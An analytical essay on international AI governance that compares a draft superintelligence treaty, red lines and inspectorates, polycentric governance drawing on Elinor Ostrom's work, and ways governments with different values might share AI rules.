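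Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states that stayed out, and those states might face sanctions. If a state inside or outside the agreement appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions" ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters.

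The enforcement clause has two weaknesses. First, a non-member would not have agreed to it, and the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, though lawyers dispute how far the right allows a state to strike first. Second, the clause lets any member act on evidence it finds credible, with the Council reviewing the action afterwards. This recreates the unilateralist's curse, because the member that most overestimates the danger could be the one that attacks.

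Because of progress in AI, a treaty drafted now would probably have to be more invasive than the 2025 text. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if AI could substantially automate AI research, regulators would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. Anthropic has since estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision.

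### Red lines and inspectorates

Other plans would restrict less. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. In it, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours they would never allow. The call leaves the exact list to governments, but its examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement.

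Red lines would let most AI development continue, so more states might accept them. Unlike the ban on nuclear launch authority, a ban on systems that can copy themselves would depend on measuring how capable a model is, and developers might discover only after training that they had crossed the line.

In 2023, leaders of OpenAI proposed an AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures collected by Scher and colleagues. An AI equivalent would inspect the largest projects and test them against safety standards, but would not necessarily stop them.

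The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA helps to enforce, has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. A similar record for an AI agreement would be a reasonable success if AI accidents are serious but survivable. Scher and colleagues' draft is much stricter because they think a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal. The choice between an inspectorate and a halt depends largely on whether they are right.

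### What governments have signed and proposed

Governments' recent initiatives are much closer to voluntary standards than to either plan. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

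Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, urging states at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

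The next day the Secretary-General told the Security Council that states should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and hold the companies that build them accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He cannot oblige any state to join such a framework.

Britain plans to seek a global AI agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already offered Britain as an "honest broker" for such an agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

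The day before, the government's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). If that is right, independent checks could reveal some dangerous models but could not certify that a model is safe.

G20 declarations are political commitments and are not legally binding. The British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks stall, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a dedicated law. The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*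 (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage.

### Whether current politics leave any room

Chatham House argued in 2026 that the political economy of AI makes binding coordination on many issues "close to impossible". The United States can regulate its leading companies at home, so an international limit offers it little. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Middle-sized powers want access to the technology more than they want rules for it.

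Regulators are also poorly equipped. Chatham House compares the €1 billion that the EU's AI Act allocated for enforcement and implementation with industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. It adds that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it harder to determine whether anyone has broken an agreement.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing is ready to sign their draft. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as greater transparency, and expect political will to grow once leaders understand the danger. That expectation is optimistic, since leaders could understand the danger and still distrust each other. But the industry no longer looks united against limits. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want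 to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Calling for a slowdown does not commit a company to admitting Chinese inspectors.

Chatham House still sees a reason to work on agreements. It expects a crisis to make coordination possible, as the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crash did, and warns that unprepared governments would then adopt bad rules. The rules might also be modest, judging by the response to Chernobyl. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents with effects across borders but does not limit what reactors anyone can build.

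### Whether institutions can come before incentives

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht goes further and argues that advocates should mostly stop trying to build institutions in advance. His example is the naval arms race after the First World War, which continued despite high costs and good arguments against it. The Washington Naval Treaty became possible in 1922 because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

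Leicht adds that governments keep changing their minds about what kind of issue AI is. Diplomats might negotiate for years about deepfakes and copyright, and then their leaders might decide that AI is a matter of jobs or national security instead and reopen the negotiations. He says this nearly happened to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about products and almost failed once AI became politically important.

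He would instead prepare narrow proposals that leaders could adopt in an emergency. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. He acknowledges that the deal did not last.

Bostrom's paper gives reasons against this kind of waiting. The Cold War superpowers both feared nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Even if every country were willing, negotiating a treaty and setting up inspections would take time, and a new technology might leave only days between the first clear warning and the disaster. Scher and colleagues likewise want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controlling one that already exists is harder.

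States have occasionally acted early. In 1995 they agreed to ban the use of laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting before a threat exists. But a weapon of limited military value is much easier to give up than AI that might decide a war.

The Washington treaty partly supports both sides. Scher and colleagues cite it because it made naval powers scrap dozens of large ships, which shows that states will sometimes accept limits below what they already have. Its timing supports Leicht, as does Japan's withdrawal, which took effect at the end of 1936. AI differs in one important way, because a navy could build too many battleships for years and still negotiate afterwards, whereas an AI race might cause irreversible harm before the incentives change. Leicht persuasively explains why early agreements fail,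 but does not show that later ones would come in time.

### Whether the enforcer could become oppressive

An authority that could stop every dangerous project might also be able to stop political opposition. Bostrom illustrates nearly perfect policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one.

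Bostrom answers that the world needs only a narrow kind of power, to prevent acts that almost everybody condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. A surveillance system might need the consent of several independent bodies before it could operate. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times could prevent a harsher one built in panic. That is possible, but governments might still expand the careful system during the next panic. Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the danger.

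Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is the greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, could gain unrivalled power. Monitoring under their draft agreement would mostly cover chips and data centres, which is far less intrusive than watching everyone. But officials could still interview AI researchers, monitor their employment and punish forbidden work. If dangerous training became possible on ordinary computers, the surveillance would have to extend to those too, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable even if feasible.

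For most countries, a more immediate worry is who would be in charge. Prime Minister Mia Mottley, who hosted the Barbados summit, said there that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Under the draft treaty, a country like hers could recommend amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them, and they would then apply to every member. The Council could admit more states, but each would have a veto, which would slow the Council's response to a technology that changes within months.

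## The case for many overlapping authorities

Under the draft treaty, a single veto could hold up a decision that every member needed. Supporters of polycentric governance want to divide that control among many authorities with overlapping powers, so that another can act when one is slow or mistaken and people can compare the results of different rules. The idea grew out of research on American suburbs, fishing villages and irrigation canals, and its value for AI depends partly on how closely AI resembles those cases.

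### From suburbs to shared fisheries

In the mid-twentieth century, reformers often wanted to merge the local governments of American cities. A metropolitan area might contain dozens of municipalities, counties and special districts for services such as water. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, questioned whether having so many governments was a problem. Critics called the arrangement a "crazy-quilt pattern" and "organized chaos". Ostrom and colleagues noted that one name for the single dominant government these critics preferred was "Gargantua".

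Different public services work best at different scales. A small town can run its own police patrols and buy laboratory work from a larger neighbour, and residents who dislike the result can move. Vincent Ostrom recalled in *Polycentricity* that he and two colleagues had called such a system polycentric a decade earlier because its many centres of decision-making were formally independent. The centres adjust to one another when they compete, make contracts, or turn to some central mechanism to settle conflicts. Governments that disagree about AI have nothing comparable to the state courts and legislatures that American suburbs could always fall back on.

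Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and a fellow political scientist, tested the idea on policing. In the 1970s she and her colleagues found no case in which a large central department did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But radio communication and crime laboratories were more efficient when only a few organisations provided them, so the findings support a mix of large and small organisations rather than small ones everywhere.

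She then studied fishing grounds, forests and canals that many people share. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued that the users of such a resource would ruin it unless an outsider imposed a solution. Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies and found many communities that had managed without an imposed solution, some for centuries. She first looked for specific rules that the successful communities had in common, but the rules varied too much from place to place. In her chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), she recalled thinking she was "a dope" because she could not find any. She looked for broader regularities instead and in 1990 proposed eight design principles.

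| Principle | What it requires | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know what the resource is and who may use it | Those who hold back know that strangers will not take what they leave |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | Those who take more also contribute more work or money | Users think the rules are fair |
| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | The rules fit local conditions |
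| Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to them | Nobody fears being the only one who complies |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated ones bring more | People learn that others noticed, but one mistake does not end trust |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | Disagreements about what a rule means do not build up |
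| Right to organise | Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules | A member who loses a vote cannot call in officials to overturn it |
| Nested layers | In large systems, small groups belong to larger ones | Larger bodies can handle the effects that groups have on each other |

Michael Cox, then a graduate student, checked the principles against 33 papers by other scholars. Ostrom reports in the chapter for Ingram and Hong that 24 of the papers supported the principles moderately or strongly and only one strongly challenged them. Cox and two co-authors later analysed 91 studies for *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found the principles well supported, although they reformulated them.

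Some critics objected that Ostrom's list of principles leaves out conditions such as small groups, active leadership and dependence on the resource. She answered that these conditions help explain whether people organise, while her principles explain why some arrangements last and others fail. That seriously limits the principles' usefulness for AI, where the immediate difficulty is getting rivals to organise at all.

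Local success may also be hard to repeat on a larger scale. Farmers in eastern Spain have run local canals for centuries, and Ostrom used them as examples. Most Spanish experts, however, doubt that the farmers themselves could change the rules. Water users' associations on the river Turia tried to coordinate their canals through a higher body, but it lasted only from 1850 to 1883.

### The fishing lottery in Alanya

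The fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, is one of the clearest cases of users making their own rules. During the 1960s more fishers began to use nets, and they came into conflict because they crowded the best sites and cut off one another's fish. They worked out a solution over about 15 years. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* describes it as it stood in the late 1970s, when the town had about 100 fishers and 45 small boats.

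Every September, the fishers who wanted to take part met in a coffee house. They agreed on a list of named sites, far enough apart that their nets would not interfere with each other, and drew lots for their starting positions. Each boat then moved one site east every day. When the migrating fish turned round in January, the boats moved west instead. If there were more boats than sites, some fishers drew blanks and rested, mended nets or fished with lines until their turn came.

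In 1983 there were 34 sites and 37 boats, so three boats had no site on any given day. Luck decided only where each boat started in the rotation. If the days without a site rotated in the same way as the sites, each boat would have fished every site once in 37 days and had three days off.

The fishers did most of the enforcement themselves. A crew whose turn it was at a good site had a strong reason to be there, so it would notice an intruder. Anyone who broke the rotation faced social disapproval, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence. The fishers left a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local gendarmes, but it was not legally binding and they were unlikely to enforce it.

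Kaivanto (2018) points out that where catches differ greatly between sites, a lottery needs some further feature to be self-enforcing. Daily rotation may have helped in Alanya, because a fisher with a poor site was due a better one later and could lose it by cheating.

The rules settled where each boat fished but did not cap its catch. Alanya is therefore better evidence that rivals can end a damaging conflict than that they can agree to hold back. The SES Library reports finding no later study of the fishery, so it is unclear how long the system lasted.

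### How much frontier AI resembles a fishery

The fishers knew who used the fishing sites, because only someone who had apprenticed on a boat knew their names and locations. Frontier developers are easy to identify too, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres. But a developer that publishes a model's weights may never learn who uses or modifies them.

In the fisheries Elinor Ostrom studied, monitors could see from the next boat when someone was putting a net in the wrong place. AI development is harder to observe. Companies can test each other's released models, and satellite images show where large data centres are, but neither method shows what a rival is training or how it uses an unreleased model. An AI regulator may therefore have to rely on what the developer reports.

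The fishers also expected to meet again next September. Leading AI companies release several models a year and deal with the same regulators and customers each time, so breaking a promise can hurt them later. A company has less reason to keep its promises if it expects one breakthrough to settle the competition, as Askell and her colleagues warned.

Penalties in Alanya could range from disapproval to exclusion, though there was no scale of fines. New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on frontier models, is closer to the textbook version of graduated penalties, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such penalties suit failures like a late report, but they are much less suitable if the first serious violation might cause a catastrophe. Even a $3 million fine is tiny for a company that spends billions on computing.

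The biggest difference between Alanya's fishery and AI development is who gets hurt. When nets tangled in Alanya, the people who had made the rules lost fish. An accident with an advanced model could harm millions of people who had no say in how the developer tested it. Ostrom's evidence therefore gives some support to agreements among developers on problems that hurt the developers themselves, such as the theft of model weights, but much less to leaving public safety to them.

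### Who would do what in a network

Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, considers AI governance polycentric in Elinor Ostrom's sense, because it has several centres of decision-making and none has final authority. The term also requires these centres to adjust to one another, and he finds some evidence that they do. Members of the US Congress, for example, consulted one of the lawmakers who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. But he warns that rules are hard to transfer from one place to another because they reflect local laws and values.

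A proposal from the Brookings Institution would build on this pattern. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, think it is too early to consolidate AI governance, because no single government or body could keep up with the technology. They would expand the existing network, in which different bodies do different jobs:

| Body | Main job |
|---|---|
| G7, a group of seven rich democracies | Start initiatives among governments that already agree on a good deal |
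| OECD, a larger club of mostly rich countries | Turn those initiatives into detailed principles and reporting systems, and bring in more countries |
| National AI safety institutes | Develop tests for advanced models and recognise each other's work |
| International standards bodies | Write technical standards that different countries' laws can use |
| United Nations | Include countries outside the smaller groups and help them gain access to AI |

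The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI shows how overlapping authorities can work. In 2023 Japan used its presidency of the group to start talks on generative AI. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, and the G7 adopted a code based on them later that year. By early 2025 the code had the support of 49 governments outside the G7, and the OECD had developed a way for companies to report on how they carried it out. This took less time than treaty negotiations usually do, but the code remained voluntary.

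Kerry and colleagues compare their network to the internet, which works without a central governing body. A loose set of organisations maintains the technical rules, and data can take another route if one connection fails. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. This concession matters because some AI mistakes may be harder to repair than a weak internet protocol. Internet users also gain directly from following common technical rules, because their machines cannot communicate otherwise, whereas an AI developer can ignore a safety rule and still have a working model.

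### When one country accepts another's checks

Mutual recognition means that jurisdictions accept each other's tests or approvals instead of repeating them. The European Union and the United States do this with many inspections of medicine factories. Each side first assessed whether the other's inspectors were good enough, and the American authorities finished assessing the EU's member states only in 2019. If safety institutes did the same, a developer could have a model tested once and present the results in several countries.

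Countries save work by accepting each other's approvals, but this can remove the protection that overlap is meant to provide. Suppose five countries test a model, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the developer needs approval from all five, the flaw gets through only if they all miss it, and the chance of that is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If approval from any one country lets the developer sell in all five, and the developer can try them in turn, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

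Real regulators are not independent in this way, since institutes that share a faulty test would all make the same mistake. Requiring five approvals would also keep a larger number of safe models off the market. Still, the example shows that the way authorities overlap matters. The strictest authority sets the standard when a developer must satisfy all of them, but the most lenient does when the developer can choose among them. Mutual recognition is safest when countries agree on minimum standards and keep checking each other's work.

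### A constitutional version

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, divide the work of governing AI according to constitutional principles. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already help determine who gets a job interview or a loan. They use this category to describe the systems' role, without claiming that AI is conscious or should have legal rights.

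In this design, some functions would stay local. Communities could assess a proposed AI system and refuse it, much as some can refuse a building project on environmental grounds. People could override AI decisions when the stakes are high, and any authority given to an AI system would expire unless somebody renewed it. Open-source, public and private developers would compete, so no single company would control the technology.

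Other functions would be centralised. National law could oblige companies that deploy AI to act in the interests of the people it affects, and could keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing. Independent bodies would have the power to demand evidence. The state would also maintain its own computing power and models so that it does not depend entirely on private companies. If AI advanced quickly enough to threaten the whole system, more authority could move to the centre temporarily, and it could move back if the rules became too rigid.

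Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their analysis to liberal democracies with market economies. In such a country, a constitution can divide powers among levels of government, and courts can settle disputes about them. No such constitution connects the United States and China, so their framework helps most with national law. Even there, it leaves open who should be responsible when a decision made with AI causes harm.

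### What other regimes suggest about centralisation

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) give the fullest comparison of one body with many in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. They looked at the history of trade, environmental and other regimes and concluded that political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness, brittleness and the difficulty of getting states to join count against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either approach.

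The history of hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, shows what can go wrong when nobody is in charge. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, and it encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the gases that rich countries should cut, so one treaty encouraged the use of chemicals that another was meant to limit. Governments resolved the conflict only in 2016, when they amended the Montreal Protocol in Kigali to phase down HFCs, and even then they allowed decades for the change.

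The UN's environment programme had no authority to make the two regimes agree. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, has been so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. This is evidence that the WTO is powerful, but not necessarily that its influence leads to good policy. Cihon and colleagues also suggest that bodies like the WTO may be powerful mainly because the United States supported them. If so, an AI organisation with the same structure but without American support would be less powerful.

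Overlapping bodies also cost more, because each needs its own staff and meetings. Poorer countries and charities cannot send people to all of them. In AI, the bodies would also compete for the same small group of technical experts.

A central body may be slow to set up, however. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks became much longer as more countries joined:

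| Trade negotiations | Countries | Time taken | Average tariff cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 1947 | 19 | 8 months | 26% |
| Uruguay Round, from 1986 | 125 | 91 months | 38% |

The number of participants was only one cause of the delay, since the Uruguay Round also dealt with services and intellectual property and created the WTO. But Cihon and colleagues identify two conditions that tend to slow agreement on new technologies, and both apply to AI. A few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know far more than most governments.

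A central body can be brittle because lobbyists have a single target and a failure affects everything the body controls. The paper cites corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, but a review committee that the WHO set up afterwards found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed the organisation's decisions. The International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming its procedures in the 1990s is a better example of rigidity. Designers can reduce the problem with expiry dates or regular renegotiation.

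States also face a trade-off between strict rules and wide participation. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left the agreement twice. For military AI, some scholars would split a comprehensive treaty into separate agreements on testing, liability and limits on use, so that a major power could join at least one. This would deliberately create a regime complex, but the states that matter most might not join the least popular agreement, probably the one limiting use.

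### Choosing a forum

Forum shopping means choosing the institution or jurisdiction whose rules suit you best. In the late twentieth century, developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development body to handle intellectual property. Richer countries, led by the United States, moved the issue first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests.

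Weaker actors also sometimes turn to a new forum when they are blocked in an existing one. Campaigners who could not get a ban on landmines through the UN's usual disarmament talks helped create a separate treaty, which governments signed in Ottawa in 1997. More than 150 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty still reduced the use of landmines in many countries, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers it was supposed to control.

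Companies can also choose among jurisdictions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries should align their rules, partly to prevent this and partly because companies struggle to know which of the many frameworks to follow. Google's philanthropic arm funded the report. The report's concern about compliance costs matches the interests of large technology companies, but those costs may burden smaller companies without legal departments even more.

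### Whether the pieces are fitting together

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues advised policymakers to watch whether different AI regimes contradicted each other, whether they took steps to cooperate, and whether anyone was filling the gaps. Expert surveys and analysis of official texts could provide the evidence. Cihon and colleagues did not recommend a central body, and the regimes' record since then is mixed.

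California and New York provide one of the best signs of cooperation. Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has required developers to report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York's legislature had passed a bill with different definitions, but the governor and lawmakers agreed to rework it to resemble California's law. A company can therefore use largely the same definition of an incident in both states, though it has 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in New York.

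The two states agreed voluntarily. California's law also allows state officials to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, which is a limited form of mutual recognition. But both states are in the same country and have Democratic governors, so their agreement is weak evidence of what rival powers would do.

Elsewhere in the United States, the rules differ more. Colorado's law on AI discrimination is based on "reasonable care", while New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. By January 2025, thirteen governors had issued orders on their state governments' use of AI, and Faveri and colleagues note that the orders did not even define AI consistently.

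Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of lawsuits may discourage states from passing new ones. Supporters of a national rule reasonably argue that complying with fifty sets of requirements could be expensive and that a model released in one state is available in all of them. But Elinor Ostrom warned that local rule-making is hard to sustain when higher officials think only they have the right to make rules.

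Companies have reduced some of the differences between jurisdictions themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. A developer that offers the same model worldwide has little reason to maintain a separate safety process for Europe, so what it does for EU regulators can also protect users elsewhere. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. The EU's share of the credit is hard to tell, because many of the same companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, or decline to sign the code, as Meta also did.

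Internationally, two overlapping bodies have merged. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, and the United States blocked the idea in the G7. The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which started with 15 members in 2020. By 2024 its members and experts overlapped so much with the OECD's that the two combined their work, with 44 governments taking part.

But new forums have appeared faster than old ones have merged. The UN's scientific panel reviews much of the same evidence as the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. That may help keep them consistent, but both also depend heavily on one person, and their findings are less independent than they look.

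### Powerful actors and missing rules

One objection to polycentric governance is that the strongest actors win in every forum. A large company or state can send lawyers to Geneva, Paris and Brussels in the same week, while a small country may have one official for all digital policy. Cihon and colleagues accept that this imbalance could make it easier for powerful actors to capture a regime complex.

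Centralisation would not necessarily help small countries, because powerful states also design central bodies to suit themselves. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have vetoes, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would at first give all executive authority to the United States and China. A small country has more influence in a single body that gives it a vote, as the UN General Assembly does, but powerful states have usually kept such bodies from making binding decisions. Shared funds for travel and technical advice would make a network fairer without a new organisation.

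The objection about gaps is more serious, because many authorities can regulate the same thing while none regulates something more dangerous. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite an MIT mapping project that found that AI rules concentrate on deployment and later monitoring, after developers have made the main design choices. Military AI is another gap. The EU's AI Act exempts it, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, does not cover national defence.

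When several authorities regulate AI, one can sometimes fill a gap that another has left. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, whereas California also requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. A single legislature might have taken years to notice this gap, or might never have filled it. However, California's rule does not cover a developer that operates only in China.

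The argument for experimenting with different rules is strong for AI in hiring or medicine and weak for hazards that a single failure could spread worldwide. A poor police force mostly harms its own city's residents, and neighbouring cities can learn from its mistakes. But if one country allows a developer to lose control of a highly capable system, careful rules elsewhere may not contain the damage.

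Cihon and colleagues allow for this kind of division, in which a central body would govern only a set of connected issues, such as high-risk military uses or large-scale computing power. Other authorities could continue to overlap on the rest. The central body would have less to negotiate than a comprehensive organisation, but it would govern the issues on which the United States and China are least willing to accept outside control.

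## The case for common rules without common values

A central body for the most dangerous AI and a looser network of authorities would both need rules that governments with very different values are willing to follow. Some political theorists think such rules are possible even if moral disagreement never ends, because people often support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a Hindu who regards cows as sacred and a campaigner who worries about methane can both support a tax on beef.

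### Three ways to share a rule

The American philosopher John Rawls expected free people to go on holding different reasonable beliefs about how to live. He thought they could still agree on principles of justice for their common institutions if each of them found reasons for those principles in their own religion or philosophy. He called this an overlapping consensus. Everyone in it believes the principles are morally right and does not merely put up with them.

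Under incompletely theorised agreement, an idea of the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people need to agree only on a rule, or on how to decide a case, and not on the theory that justifies it. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that supporters of fiercely opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

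A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps out of self-interest, without thinking it just. Rawls's example was the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Both sides still believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so either might have ended the toleration once it was strong enough. Rawls wanted something more stable, which the English philosopher John Gray thought was asking too much. Gray argued in 2000 that people can live well in many ways, that no theory can rank them all, and that politics should aim at peaceful coexistence between rival ways of life.

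### A ban on dangerous releases

Suppose several governments agree to ban companies from releasing AI models that would help people make biological weapons. The text of the ban could be identical under all three kinds of agreement, but the governments would have different reasons to keep it.

| Kind of agreement | Why a government keeps the ban | What happens if it becomes much stronger than its rivals |
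|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus | Its own moral tradition condemns such releases, whether because life is sacred, because people have rights or because too many would die | It still has the same reason to comply |
| Incompletely theorised agreement | Its officials accept this particular rule and have never settled why | It may keep the rule but argue about cases that nobody foresaw |
| Modus vivendi | It fears what its rivals would release in reply | It may leave |

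The truce is fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government would gain 2, in sales and influence, by letting its companies release such models, but would lose 5 when its rival did the same in reply. It does better to keep the truce. If it then develops vaccines that cut the loss to 1, it gains 1 overall by leaving, although nobody's values have changed. A government that also thought the releases wrong, and counted that as a further loss of 3, would stay, though a large enough gain could still tempt it to leave.

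An incompletely theorised agreement would probably first run into trouble when someone asked for an exception. The government with the new vaccines might want to give its own researchers a forbidden model so that they could design more. Officials who had agreed on the rule but not on its purpose would have little basis for deciding whether to allow this.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of agreement they are looking at. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 describes using such weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", which sounds like an overlapping consensus, but the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme. A ban on releasing AI models would be easier to monitor in one respect, because everyone can see when a company publishes one.

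### Fair principles for AI systems

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the task is not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Reasonable people would disagree about whether an AI system should give priority to the worst-off, imitate a virtuous person, or protect the bonds between people, as the southern African philosophy of ubuntu recommends. Even someone who had found the correct theory could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose one group's values on the rest and might lead to domination.

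Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept from different starting points. Within one country, an AI system could follow the principles of justice that its society already supports. For example, Americans have used their legal system's ideas of fairness to criticise software that recommends which prisoners to parole. But some societies support oppressive practices, so he thinks AI will also need more global principles, and human rights are one candidate. He also thinks it may be too early for a worldwide consensus on AI.

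Another of his proposals uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people imagine choosing principles for AI without knowing their wealth, religion or nationality. Someone who might turn out to be poor or to belong to a minority has reason to reject principles that favour the powerful. This is a good test of whether a rule is fair, but it gives a real government no new reason to comply, since it knows how strong it is.

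*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) shifts the emphasis to real decision-making. Developers often aim for systems that follow their users' intentions, or that are helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling object that these aims give too little guidance when several people are involved and ignore the need to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes and vary with context.

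A rule that makes a model refuse every question about viruses protects the public but may also block a doctor working on a vaccine. Both the doctor and the public have a claim to fair treatment, and "be harmless" gives no guidance on how to weigh their claims. A fair process for setting the rule might allow access for registered laboratories. But if people could not agree on which process was fair, the disagreement would only move from the rule to the process.

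### Agreeing on a policy and leaving the theory open

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to a dispute among AI policy researchers. Some worried mainly about existing harms such as biased algorithms, and others about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorised agreement when people share an urgent practical problem but cannot resolve their disagreement soon.

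Both groups could support more caution about publishing research that is easy to misuse. One group might worry about giving criminals new tools, and the other about the open development of very advanced AI. Both could also support limits on AI that manipulates people's political views. Such tools threaten privacy and autonomy now, and a future government might use similar ones to make its values permanent.

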